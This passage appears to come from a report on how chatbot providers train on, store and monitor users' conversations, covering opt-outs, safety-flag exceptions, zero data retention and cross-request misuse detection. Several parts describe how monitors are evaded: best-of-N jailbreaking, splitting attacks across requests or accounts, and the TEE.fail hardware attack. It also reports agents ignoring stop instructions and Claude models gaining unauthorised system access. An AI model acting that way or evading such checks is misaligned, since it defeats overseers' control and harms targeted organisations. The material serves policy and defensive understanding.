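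The risk for one ordinary chat is therefore probably much lower than for a bestseller, although text that a user pastes into dozens of conversations, such as a signature with a phone number, is at greater risk. The risk also depends on how the provider uses the chat. A reward model produces only a score, so it can't reproduce a resignation letter, but a chatbot fine-tuned on the letter might.

Outsiders would struggle to measure how much a model has memorised from users' chats. To prove that a model has memorised a passage, researchers usually compare its output with the original. They can do that with a novel or a web page, but they don't have other people's private chats. Only the provider, or a user testing for their own text, could make the comparison.

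Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Privacy is not just memorization* that the focus on repeated text is too narrow. Their privacy concerns also include how companies obtain users' consent and what a system can infer by combining scattered details. Project Lily illustrates their point because a contractor can read a conversation before any model trains on it.

### What six developers' policies allow

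An account's default settings mostly determine whether its chats can be used for training. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers chose members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and noted that by some estimates these companies had nearly 90 per cent of the American chatbot market.

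The Stanford researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed the links to anything that covered its consumer chatbot. They also opened new accounts and collected the documents shown during sign-up and in the settings. They found 28 documents in all, according to *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. At least six of OpenAI's policies applied to ChatGPT.

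They then coded the documents by hand, marking passages about particular practices. Most of their categories came from California's consumer privacy law, which all six companies have to follow for users in that state. They added some from European law and some for practices specific to AI, such as training on chats. They wanted to know whether the companies train on chats, what personal data they use, and how users can refuse.

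All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Some kept the data indefinitely, and some offered no way to opt out. The policies allowed companies to use uploaded files and sensitive details such as health information. Only some companies said they de-identified personal information before training. Some allowed human reviewers to read transcripts. King and colleagues concluded that the policies often left out essential information.

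Four of the six developers appeared to include children's chats in training. Google planned to train on teenagers' data if they opted in, Microsoft collected data from under-18s but said it didn't use it to build language models, and Anthropic barred under-18s but didn't require proof of age. In October 2026, a proposed class action accused OpenAI of training on data from millions of young ChatGPT users without valid consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. OpenAI now lets parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's control whether it may train on the teenager's conversations.

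The study is good evidence of what the companies permit themselves to do. The researchers read policies and did not inspect systems, so they write that developers "appear to" train on chats, and they can't show how many chats are used or whether the companies' redaction works. The study left out companies outside the United States and products that embed a chatbot in another service, such as Claude in Slack. The policies have also changed since May 2025.

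King and colleagues recommend that companies ask users to opt in before training on their chats. Stanford HAI also recommends filtering personal information from chats by default. Requiring users to opt in would probably leave companies with much less training data, since many people never change a setting. Companies want more data partly because they have already collected much of the useful text on the public web.

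### Anthropic's 2025 change

Anthropic used to be an exception among the large chatbot companies because it did not train on ordinary consumer chats without users' permission. In September 2025 it changed its terms to allow training on chats from Free, Pro and Max accounts unless the user opted out. The change came after the date King and colleagues give for the policies they studied, so their finding about all six companies presumably reflects the new terms.

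Anthropic writes of users who "allow" it to use their chats, while Stanford HAI describes training as the default. Both descriptions fit the notice Anthropic showed existing users when it introduced the change. The training switch was already on, so a user who clicked the accept button without touching the switch had technically given permission.

The choice also affects storage. If training is on, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats and coding sessions in its training pipelines for up to five years. That gives the company time to train several generations of models on the same conversation, but it also means that a weakness in the de-identification could expose people long after they wrote the text.

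The five-year period applies only to chats started or resumed after the user turns the setting on, so it also covers a years-old conversation that the user reopens to ask one more question. If the user later turns the setting off, Anthropic stops using their chats, old and new, for training, except in runs that have already begun.

### Current defaults

OpenAI's opt-out is narrower than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI promises not to train its models on new conversations, but makes no such promise about earlier ones. Someone who opts out after discussing a divorce with ChatGPT for a year can't assume that OpenAI will exclude those chats from training.

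The table shows the defaults by product and date. The entry for Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek comes from Christakis' comparison, and the entry for Meta AI, Copilot and Nova comes from King and colleagues.

| Product and date | Training by default | What the user or organisation can change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts (August 2026) | Yes | Can opt out for new conversations |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max (July 2026) | Yes | Can opt out for old and new chats, except in training already under way |
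| Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, consumer accounts (2026) | Yes | Depends on the provider |
| Meta AI, Copilot and Amazon Nova (May 2025) | Yes | Depends on the provider, some of the six in the study offered no opt-out |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare (December 2026) | No | Organisation can share data where OpenAI offers the option |
| OpenAI API (December 2026) | No | Organisation can opt in |

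Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has a separate setting for training on full environments, meaning the files and software it works in. Changing the ChatGPT training setting doesn't affect it, so a programmer who has opted out in ChatGPT still needs to check Codex. OpenAI may also use conversations with its support team to improve its models if the account's training setting is on.

Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its business products or its API. Companies pay for these services under contracts and may send their customers' data through them, so training on that data by default would make many of these services hard to sell.

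A business can still choose to contribute data. OpenAI invites API customers to share feedback, test results, fine-tuning data or their ordinary prompts and outputs, for a single project or the whole organisation. It uses the shared data to study usage, measure quality and guide future training. Because the organisation makes that choice, a customer using a shop's chatbot may have no setting of their own to turn off.

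## How monitoring and training differ, and where they overlap

The shop can opt its customers out of training, but it can't opt them out of the abuse-monitoring classifiers, even with zero data retention (ZDR). The table compares abuse monitoring with training on conversations.

| | Abuse monitoring | Training on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To detect and stop misuse | To improve the model's answers |
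| What triggers it | Any prompt triggers the automated checks, and a flag or a pattern of behaviour can trigger a safety review | The account's training setting or a rating allows it, and the provider then selects chats |
| Who or what reads the text | Classifiers, sometimes safety reviewers | Redaction and training software, sometimes quality reviewers |
| What it produces | A score, sometimes a decision such as a refusal, a ban or a report to the police | Changed weights |
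| How long the effect lasts | Moments for a blocked answer, years for a stored score, indefinitely for some bans | As long as anyone uses the model or a later one built from it |
| Whether the provider can undo it | It can reverse a ban but can't take back a report to the police | Only by retraining, or approximately by machine unlearning |
| Whether the user can refuse | No, though some business customers can limit storage and human review | Usually, with exceptions |

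A mistake in monitoring mostly affects the person who wrote the prompt. Someone who is wrongly banned will notice and can appeal. Training on one chat has a tiny effect on everyone who uses the later model, and nobody can trace any answer back to it.

A safety review can also produce training data. When a reviewer decides that a flagged poisoning scene is fiction, the provider can use the scene and its correct label to train a better classifier.

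### Flagged chats after an opt-out

Anthropic's opt-out doesn't cover every chat. In its consumer privacy policy of 8 July 2026 (copy at ConductAtlas), Anthropic writes that even after a user opts out, "we will use Inputs and Outputs for model improvement" if a conversation is flagged for safety review. It may do this to detect harmful content better, enforce its policies or "advance AI safety research".

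Anthropic's exception for flagged chats is older than its current default. In its *Privacy Policy* (2024), which took effect on 13 May of that year, Anthropic promised not to train on consumer chats unless it had flagged them, the user had reported them or the user had opted in. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) mentions the exceptions for flagged and reported chats in describing the new terms, but both were already in the 2024 policy. Under the new terms, Anthropic may train on consumer chats unless the user opts out, and it may train on flagged chats even then.

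The wording has also become broader. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it "may" use flagged chats to improve its detection and enforcement, including by training models for its Trust and Safety team. By January 2026 it had changed "may" to "will" and added safety research as a purpose. The July revision barely changed this part. However, Anthropic's August 2026 help page for consumers, *Is my data used for model training?*, uses "may" and mentions only detection and enforcement.

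In 2024 Anthropic said it used flagged text to train both its safety classifiers and "internal generative models", which produce text. It separated this text from the user's ID but could restore the link to enforce its rules. The less specific 2026 clause doesn't limit the exception to classifiers or make clear whether safety research could include changes to the Claude models that the public uses.

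Other providers probably do this too. According to Christakis, most reserve the right to use chats for safety after an opt-out, including to train classifiers, and Anthropic is unusually precise about the limits of its opt-out. OpenAI promises that after an opt-out "new conversations will not be used to train our models". Its help page on training lists feedback as an exception but doesn't mention flagged chats, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI counts its classifiers among "our models".

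### What could leak from each kind of model

Like a reward model, a classifier trained on the poisoning scene returns only a score, so a stranger can't ask it to continue the scene. Using a technique called membership inference, someone who already has the scene might be able to tell from an unusually confident score that the classifier was trained on it. This could reveal that the provider once flagged the scene, but it wouldn't give the text to anyone who didn't have it. Users of a hosted chatbot also don't normally see the scores, only whether the system blocked something.

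This protection depends mainly on what the classifier can output. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, which can generate text in their original form. Training a model to give a chat the right score is less likely to make it memorise the chat than training it to predict the next word, but its weights could still contain parts of the chat. An "internal generative model" trained on the same scene could reproduce part of it for an employee.

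A public chatbot could reproduce memorised text from a private chat for anyone, but Christakis points out that a stranger looking for that chat normally doesn't have its opening lines to use as a prompt. Christakis also cites Google's tests of its Gemini 2 models. Google found no personal information in the outputs it classified as memorised, although its detection methods could have missed some.

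According to Christakis, there appear to be few publicly documented cases of a mainstream chatbot harmfully repeating someone's identifiable private chat. This is only weak reassurance, because a user who receives a sentence from a stranger's chat would rarely recognise where it came from.

### Should users be able to refuse the safety exception?

People who misuse a chatbot have a good reason to opt out of training. If their opt-outs also covered safety training, the provider would lose many of the examples of misuse it most needs.

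As an invented example, suppose a service flags 2,000 conversations in a month, half of them abusive, and that the users behind 90 per cent of the abusive conversations and 20 per cent of the harmless ones have opted out of training. If the provider respected every opt-out, it could train on 100 abusive conversations and 800 harmless ones. About 11 per cent of its training examples would be abusive, compared with 50 per cent of all flagged conversations. The developers could correct for this if they knew the true proportion, but they couldn't recover examples of a new fraud method that appeared only in the 900 excluded abusive conversations.

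The exception can also help harmless users who opt out. A toxicologist or defence lawyer may turn off training because their work is confidential, and may ask questions that sound dangerous. A classifier that never trains on such questions is likely to keep flagging them.

However, the exception weakens the opt-out for some of the conversations people most want to protect. Questions about suicide, domestic violence or drugs are more likely to trigger a classifier than routine requests. Many flags are wrong, and users often don't learn about them, so they can't object. ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Safety-Flagging Carve-Out* criticises Anthropic's policy for not defining its flagging criteria in practical terms. Users therefore can't predict which chats the opt-out will cover, and Anthropic could widen the exception just by making a classifier more sensitive.

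Providers also have other sources of examples, such as the model-generated text Anthropic used for its weapons classifiers. Generated examples reduce the need for users' text, but they can't replace all real examples because they may not include tricks the developers haven't thought of.

The case for the exception is strongest when a reviewer has confirmed the abuse and the provider uses the text only to train classifiers. It is much weaker for open-ended research. Asking a fraudster for permission to use a chat would be pointless, but the provider could ask a user whose chat a reviewer has cleared. It would then have to tell the user that someone had read the chat.

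### What a thumbs-up can release

Suppose a ChatGPT user has opted out of training. They describe their debts and a dispute with their landlord, then click thumbs-up because they like the letter ChatGPT drafted. OpenAI may now train on the entire conversation.

xAI has a similar rule for Grok. Christakis found it on a help page but not next to the opt-out setting itself, where users would be more likely to see it. For Gemini, Christakis found that Google doesn't use future chats to improve its models if the user turns off Keep activity and sends no feedback.

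Christakis names OpenAI and xAI as the providers where a single click can override the opt-out, but Anthropic's privacy policy has an equivalent exception for material users report through its feedback tools. When a user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation. It separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it and doesn't combine it with the user's other chats. It also leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied it into the chat.

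The same can happen at work. Anthropic doesn't train on content from its business products by default, but the business version of the same help article, also called *Is my data used for model training?*, says the company may train on chats that users report with the thumbs buttons. An employee who rates an answer about a client's contract could therefore allow Anthropic to train on text that the employer expected to be excluded.

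Developers have a good reason to collect the whole conversation when a user rates a response, because a thumbs-down on "Yes, that should be fine" means little without the question. But a rating button is a poor way to ask for permission, especially from someone who has already opted out. Providers could ask first or collect only the rating. Until they do, users who have opted out can avoid sharing conversations this way by not rating responses.

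### Christakis' study of five chatbots

Between 1 and 23 February 2026, Christakis compared the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using privacy policies, terms of use, help pages, company announcements, and the settings and warnings in the apps. Where a provider's documents were unclear or inconsistent, Christakis reported that as a finding instead of guessing. The study excludes business accounts, APIs, children's accounts and voice modes. It also excludes Copilot and Meta AI because they are built into larger products whose own rules affect users' privacy.

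Providers use the word "improve" for several practices. It can mean training the next chatbot, adjusting the current one, training safety classifiers, or studying how people use the product and fixing faults. Most users see a single switch and can't tell which of these it affects.

Some training settings also control unrelated features. Gemini's "Keep activity" setting both saves the user's history and allows training, so someone who wants to come back to a long conversation about their health also has to allow training. ChatGPT keeps the history when the user turns off training, and Christakis treats this as a benchmark for other providers.

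Of the five companies, only Google clearly warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Users generally can't find out whether someone has selected a particular chat for review.

A provider can also use chats to personalise advertising, which is separate from monitoring and training. On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. Personalised advertising was on by default and could draw on past chats and saved memories. Its setting was separate from the training opt-out.

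Christakis also asked each chatbot how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a chat would reach other users. All five first described the risk as very low, extremely low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out, replacing real details with placeholders or running a model on the user's own computer. Chatbots often give wrong answers about their own data practices, as Christakis acknowledges, so the test is better evidence of what chatbots tell users than of what the companies do.

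In the study's ten recommendations, Christakis asks providers to distinguish between training, product analytics and safety uses in their settings, and to stop a rating from overriding a user's opt-out, or at least to warn users first. Christakis does not propose letting users turn off safety monitoring, so a separate safety setting would be useful mainly if it let them refuse something else, such as the use of their flagged chats in research.

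Another recommendation is that providers tell users when someone escalates their chat for review, or give them a log of who has accessed it. This would make the safety exception much easier to challenge. Providers would need to delay some notices, since telling someone planning an attack that staff have read their messages could make an investigation harder.

The most ambitious proposal is "Sealed Mode", a clearly labelled part of a consumer chatbot for sensitive subjects, starting with health. Christakis lists six protections:

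- no training on these chats, apart from narrow safety exceptions that the provider defines in advance
- a health profile that the user can see and delete, and that the ordinary chatbot can't use
- no advertising, and no use of the chats to choose advertisements elsewhere
- short storage periods and rapid deletion
- no routine human review, with escalation only under set criteria
- stricter access controls, including logs that staff can't alter and regular independent reviews

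Unlike a temporary chat, Sealed Mode would restrict what the provider's staff and systems could do with a conversation. It could also remember a patient's medicines and allergies between conversations.

People could use Sealed Mode to hide abuse, so Christakis proposes limiting it to health questions, keeping some automated checks and allowing human review in exceptional cases. The subject limit would stop someone from using the mode to write phishing emails. But a nurse and a poisoner could both ask a health question about the lethal dose of a medicine, so detecting misuse would depend mostly on the automated checks. These would make the same kinds of mistakes as they do elsewhere, and fewer people would be available to correct them.

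Christakis cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing, a confidential computing system for AI features in WhatsApp, as evidence that the technology is feasible. Apple's servers don't keep a request after answering it, so its system isn't an example of how to store a long-term health profile without giving staff access. Christakis suggests encrypting stored chats on the user's device and leaves the exact design to providers. The protections would also need independent verification, for example through a certification scheme or a regulator. Otherwise users would again have to trust the provider's description.

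### One prompt in five settings

Suppose a woman writes: "My husband hits me. How can I save money and leave without him finding out?" The question is lawful and very private, but a classifier might flag it because it mentions violence. In the first three rows of the table, she asks ChatGPT from a personal account. In the last two, she asks the chatbot on a charity's website, which runs on OpenAI's API. The entries reflect OpenAI's terms between August and December 2026.

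| Setting | Screened? | Stored by OpenAI? | Open to human reading at OpenAI? | Open to training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer default | Yes | Until she deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes, for abuse, support, legal matters and quality review | Yes |
| Training opt-out | Yes | Until she deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes, but not for quality review | No, unless she rates an answer |
| Temporary chat | Yes | Not in her history, but possibly a copy for up to 30 days | Yes, but presumably not for quality review | No, unless she saves it and has training on |
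| Ordinary API | Yes | In a log for up to 30 days, and possibly as a saved response | Yes, for example to investigate abuse | No, unless the charity opts in |
| ZDR | Yes | No, with listed exceptions | No, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | No, unless the charity opts in |

A temporary chat could protect a woman whose husband picks up her phone, because he won't find the conversation in her history. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says she must decide before her first message whether ChatGPT may use her saved memories. Even if she says no, ChatGPT's safety features may use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. If she uses a custom GPT that sends data to another company, that company may keep the data for more than 30 days.

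In the last two rows she has to trust the charity as well as OpenAI, since even ZDR restricts only what OpenAI keeps.

ZDR gives her the strongest protection from OpenAI's staff. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promises that its staff can't review customers' content, apart from the flagged images. But if OpenAI excludes a model from a customer's ZDR arrangement to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can keep flagged content and have people review it.

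With Claude, some of the answers would be different. If she had opted out and a classifier flagged her question, Anthropic could still use it to train safety models. Anthropic doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude, but its help article doesn't specify whether the safety exception applies to a flagged incognito chat. For business customers with ZDR, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2 require 30 days of storage unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. A charity that wanted to use Fable 5.2 would therefore normally have to let Anthropic store her message.

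OpenAI's existing checks for zero-data-retention customers evaluate each interaction separately. That is enough to screen a single question, but someone could divide a harmful project into dozens of requests that each look harmless.

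## Monitoring across many requests without showing content to staff

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example of such a divided project in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either question could come from an employee whose job is to protect the company, but together they could be preparation for a cyberattack.

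A provider has to keep something from the first conversation until the second arrives to connect the two. Many business customers had chosen zero data retention (ZDR) so that providers would keep nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly argued for different approaches in 2026, then both built systems that can store the text under the customer's control and let software analyse it without showing it to the provider's staff.

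### Why single requests are not enough

One suspicious request is weak evidence, but several can add up. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as other users to send each of several kinds of request. If the requests are independent, the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are

odds after n suspicious requests = odds before × 3ⁿ

The probability is about 3 in 10,000 after one such request and about 40 per cent after eight. The real figure after eight would be lower, because the requests are not independent. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, might well send all eight.

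Some attacks rely on repetition, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic gives as an example. The attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. If each variation has a probability p of working, the chance that at least one of N works is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With a 1 per cent chance per attempt and 300 attempts, that is about 95 per cent. A classifier that checks each prompt separately and blocks 99 per cent of them will therefore probably let at least one of the 300 through, but 300 nearly identical requests are easy to notice in a log.

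Someone using a stolen password or access key may send requests that look ordinary and stand out only because the account's owner never sends anything similar. Attackers can also spread their work across several accounts or AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

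Misuse may also come from the model itself. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after the user told it to stop. Nobody can detect this from the agent's last action alone. Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

A provider doesn't necessarily have to keep the text to detect such patterns. It could keep a running score for each account, as Microsoft does on Azure. But a score only reflects what the classifiers were built to detect at the time. If the provider later learns about a new method of attack, it can search stored text for earlier uses, which it can't do with scores alone. With the text, it can also check whether a flag was right.

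In August, Anthropic and OpenAI both relied on signals derived from the text, but they disagreed about how much of the original text someone also needed to keep. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, regards this as the main difference between their positions. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a report in the Chinese trade press, he thought Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer.

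### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as its first Covered Models and began storing everything customers sent to them, and the models' answers, for 30 days. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5 is available only to approved partners.

The rule affected only organisations with ZDR, since Anthropic already stored other customers' content. Organisations that used Claude directly from Anthropic could turn storage on for one workspace and keep ZDR in the others. Those on Microsoft Foundry, a platform for AI models, needed a separate Azure subscription to do this. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, the stored text stayed with the cloud company.

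Many businesses decided not to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models, declined to run its verified tests because that would have required giving Anthropic its secret questions. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that privacy obligations prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models.

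Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later explained some of these objections. A company that lets another supplier hold its data may have to notify all its customers and change their contracts. Some rules also restrict who may see legally privileged documents, drug-safety reports or financial information that isn't yet public. Under such rules, even a trained Anthropic reviewer with a legitimate reason to check a flag might not be allowed to read the text.

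Anthropic had warned in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could seriously harm its business, especially if competitors didn't follow (OpenAI did not). But it also wrote that the rule was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

### OpenAI's preview and Anthropic's change of course

On 19 August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for detecting patterns across requests, and promised that it would work with zero data retention. OpenAI said some recent models required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, a clear reference to Anthropic. The system was still being tested with early customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that OpenAI had not yet published the technical details.

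A day later, Bloomberg broke the news that Anthropic had changed its plan. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including members of an association of security chiefs from the largest American banks. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to give way. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the company makes most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing for an expected stock-market listing.

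As The Stack explained, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor after the change. Anthropic no longer holds the data or has its own employees review it, but its systems still analyze it across requests. Some headlines therefore overstated the change by describing it as the end of the retention requirement.

OpenAI began phasing in its system for API customers on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the American consultancy Convective. On 24 November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic's system had entered public beta, a test phase open to eligible customers.

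As of late November 2026, Anthropic still stores content for at least 30 days by default on all six of its Covered Models. Only eligible customers can get temporary zero data retention for the three Fable models, and only for "their own internal business applications", so a public chatbot on a charity's website might not qualify. Companies that build products on Claude can offer this temporary arrangement to their business customers only under terms they agree with Anthropic.

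Neither company's system covers consumer accounts.

### Following a request through each system

Suppose a bank uses OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which requires it to set up storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account. A programmer at the bank asks a model how to read passwords from a computer's memory, and the model answers or refuses as usual. If a safety classifier refers the exchange for further analysis, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the bank's storage with an expiry date 30 days later. The bank must not delete the record before then. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.

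OpenAI's software can then analyse this exchange together with related ones. If it finds a dangerous pattern, OpenAI's staff see the category of activity and its severity. The bank receives the full alert and can investigate with its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can send OpenAI the relevant text. Convective bases much of this account on OpenAI's implementation guide.

Anthropic's system appears to store more. According to Pogorelec, customers keep the prompts and outputs in their own cloud environment, and neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of recent traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. When they find a possible threat, they create a "Safety Case" that contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security team can retrieve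 it from its storage or import it into the software it uses to monitor other threats.

| | Private Safety Processing with ZDR (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Text that goes into storage | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling policy selects | Prompts and outputs, with no mention of sampling |
| Location | The customer's Amazon or Azure storage | The customer's Amazon or Google storage, with Azure planned |
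| Encryption keys | If the customer uses its own keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the text | The customer's own keys, if it turns this option on |
| Who runs the analysis | OpenAI | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on the platforms they manage |
| What the provider's staff see | Category and severity of an alert | No prompts or outputs, other details not specified |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer |

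Reports from September differ on how long Anthropic's customers have to keep the text. DeepLearning.AI's comparison gives 30 days, while The Stack reports that customers can apply their own retention policies.

Storing only selected exchanges reduces the amount of sensitive text kept, but it can prevent the system from linking requests that belong to the same attack. Suppose an attack consists of 20 requests that each look too harmless for a classifier to refer, and the system stores 5 per cent of requests at random. The chance that it stores at least two of the 20, the minimum needed to link any of them, is only about 26 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and in practice a classifier would probably refer some of the requests. A full record avoids these gaps, but it gives anyone who breaks into the customer's cloud account weeks of its most sensitive conversations.

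It is also unclear how well either system can detect an attacker who uses accounts at several companies. Anthropic gave correlation across accounts as a main reason for storing text, and OpenAI mentioned attackers who coordinate across accounts. If each company's text stays in its own storage, the provider must combine signals from separate places. Neither provider explained in its announcement how it would do this.

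Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, though customers pay their cloud company to store and transfer the data. In the September announcement, customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review were separate options, so a customer that wanted all three had to turn on each one.

### When the customer has to investigate

Both systems give the customer work that the provider's safety team would otherwise do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warned companies that they would have to find staff to deal with the alerts. The analyst Gogia similarly argued that OpenAI's system moves the burden of investigation instead of removing it.

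The bank is often better placed to do this work. It can quickly check whether the programmer who asked about passwords belongs to its security team, while a reviewer at OpenAI would have to guess from the text. The bank's investigators may already have permission to see the customer records in the conversation.

But this arrangement depends on the customer being honest. If a company's managers are using a model to plan an attack, the alert goes to the people who caused it. The provider can still suspend the account based on the alert's category and severity, but it can't read the conversations to check whether the alert is right. It must either act on an alert that could be a false positive or ask the suspect for evidence. Providers can reduce this risk by being careful about which customers they approve.

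The companies may also learn less from their mistakes. Anthropic does not use text from Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to train models or classifiers, according to Pogorelec. Consumers get a weaker promise, since Anthropic can train safety models on their flagged chats even after they opt out. But if the classifiers keep flagging legitimate security work at a bank, Anthropic can't use those conversations to correct the classifiers.

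### Private Retention and Safety Retention

OpenAI's API documentation, as of November 2026, describes two further arrangements, Private Retention and Safety Retention, under which OpenAI stores the content itself. They apply when OpenAI excludes a model from a customer's zero data retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring.

Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps content in encrypted abuse monitoring logs on infrastructure it manages. Its automated systems can analyse the logs, but no person reviews them unless the law requires it. For at least two of its text interfaces, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests.

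OpenAI can apply Safety Retention when it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It can then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and people can read that content. Unflagged content stays under the customer's existing retention arrangement.

A customer that accepts software processing its text but has strict rules about human readers would probably prefer Private Retention, even though OpenAI may then store some harmless requests. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may store less of the customer's text, but a reviewer can see text that was flagged by mistake. Hospitals with the right healthcare agreement can use either arrangement for patients' information, so under Safety Retention a reviewer might read part of a patient's record.

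The exception for suspected child sexual abuse images applies to Private Retention as well.

### What a customer's own keys protect

In August, OpenAI described an option to store content on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the keys. Both companies already offer customer-managed keys for other stored data.

OpenAI generates a data key and uses it to encrypt the text. It then asks the customer's key management service, usually part of the customer's cloud account, to encrypt the data key with a master key that never leaves the service. OpenAI stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted text. To read the text, OpenAI must first ask the customer's service to decrypt the data key.

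The customer can refuse such requests by withdrawing permission, and then OpenAI can't decrypt anything new. The customer may also be able to see when the provider used the key. Anthropic says the customer's cloud provider keeps an audit log of every operation Anthropic performs with the key.

Those logs show that somebody used the key, but not what the software did with the text afterwards. To save time, OpenAI keeps decrypted data keys in its servers' memory instead of contacting the customer's service each time, so one log entry could correspond to many readings. Withdrawing permission also may not take full effect until the servers discard those keys.

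The keys a customer uses to encrypt its saved conversations may not protect the logs kept under Private Retention. According to OpenAI's documentation, its key management service applies to application state, such as saved conversations. The documentation describes the logs as encrypted, but refers customers to an appendix of OpenAI's technical white paper for more information on that arrangement.

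### Sealed hardware

Encryption keys alone can't protect text from misuse while the provider's servers process it. Trusted execution environments are meant to address this. They are parts of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. The processor encrypts the sealed part's memory, so an employee who logs in to the server sees only scrambled data.

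The hardware can also prove to a distant device which software it is running. Engineers call this remote attestation, and it works roughly as follows:

1. As the server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. Even a tiny change to the software produces a different hash.
2. The hardware signs the hash, together with a new public encryption key, using a secret key that the manufacturer has built into the chip.
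3. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
4. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the prompt with the public key. Only the sealed software has the matching private key, so the prompt remains unreadable to other machines on the way.

Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to inspect the program to determine whether it is harmless. Apple publishes the software for Private Cloud Compute and lists each release in a public log that it can't alter without detection. Users' devices send requests only to servers whose software is in the log. The servers have no remote login for administrators, and they can send out only the kinds of log entries and measurements that Apple specified in advance.

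Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, which the company described in April 2025, works similarly. The phone compares the server's software with a list that an outside party maintains. Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it for Google and concluded that the design greatly limits the risk of users' data being exposed, unless Google as an organisation decides to expose it.

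That exception matters because the provider controls the building and the machines. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack on the sealed environments of Intel and AMD server processors. They attached a device that cost less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys, including some that an attacker could use to fake an attestation. The provider's own technicians already have the physical access needed for this attack, while an outsider would have to get into a guarded data centre.

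Providers can still monitor for abuse when prompts are processed in sealed hardware. A classifier can run inside the sealed part and block an answer without anyone outside seeing the text. The software could also send out a short alert, and outside researchers could inspect the software to confirm that the alert contains no content. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues for this approach. Tetali writes that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without making routine human access the default, and that they are stronger than a policy because outsiders can audit them.

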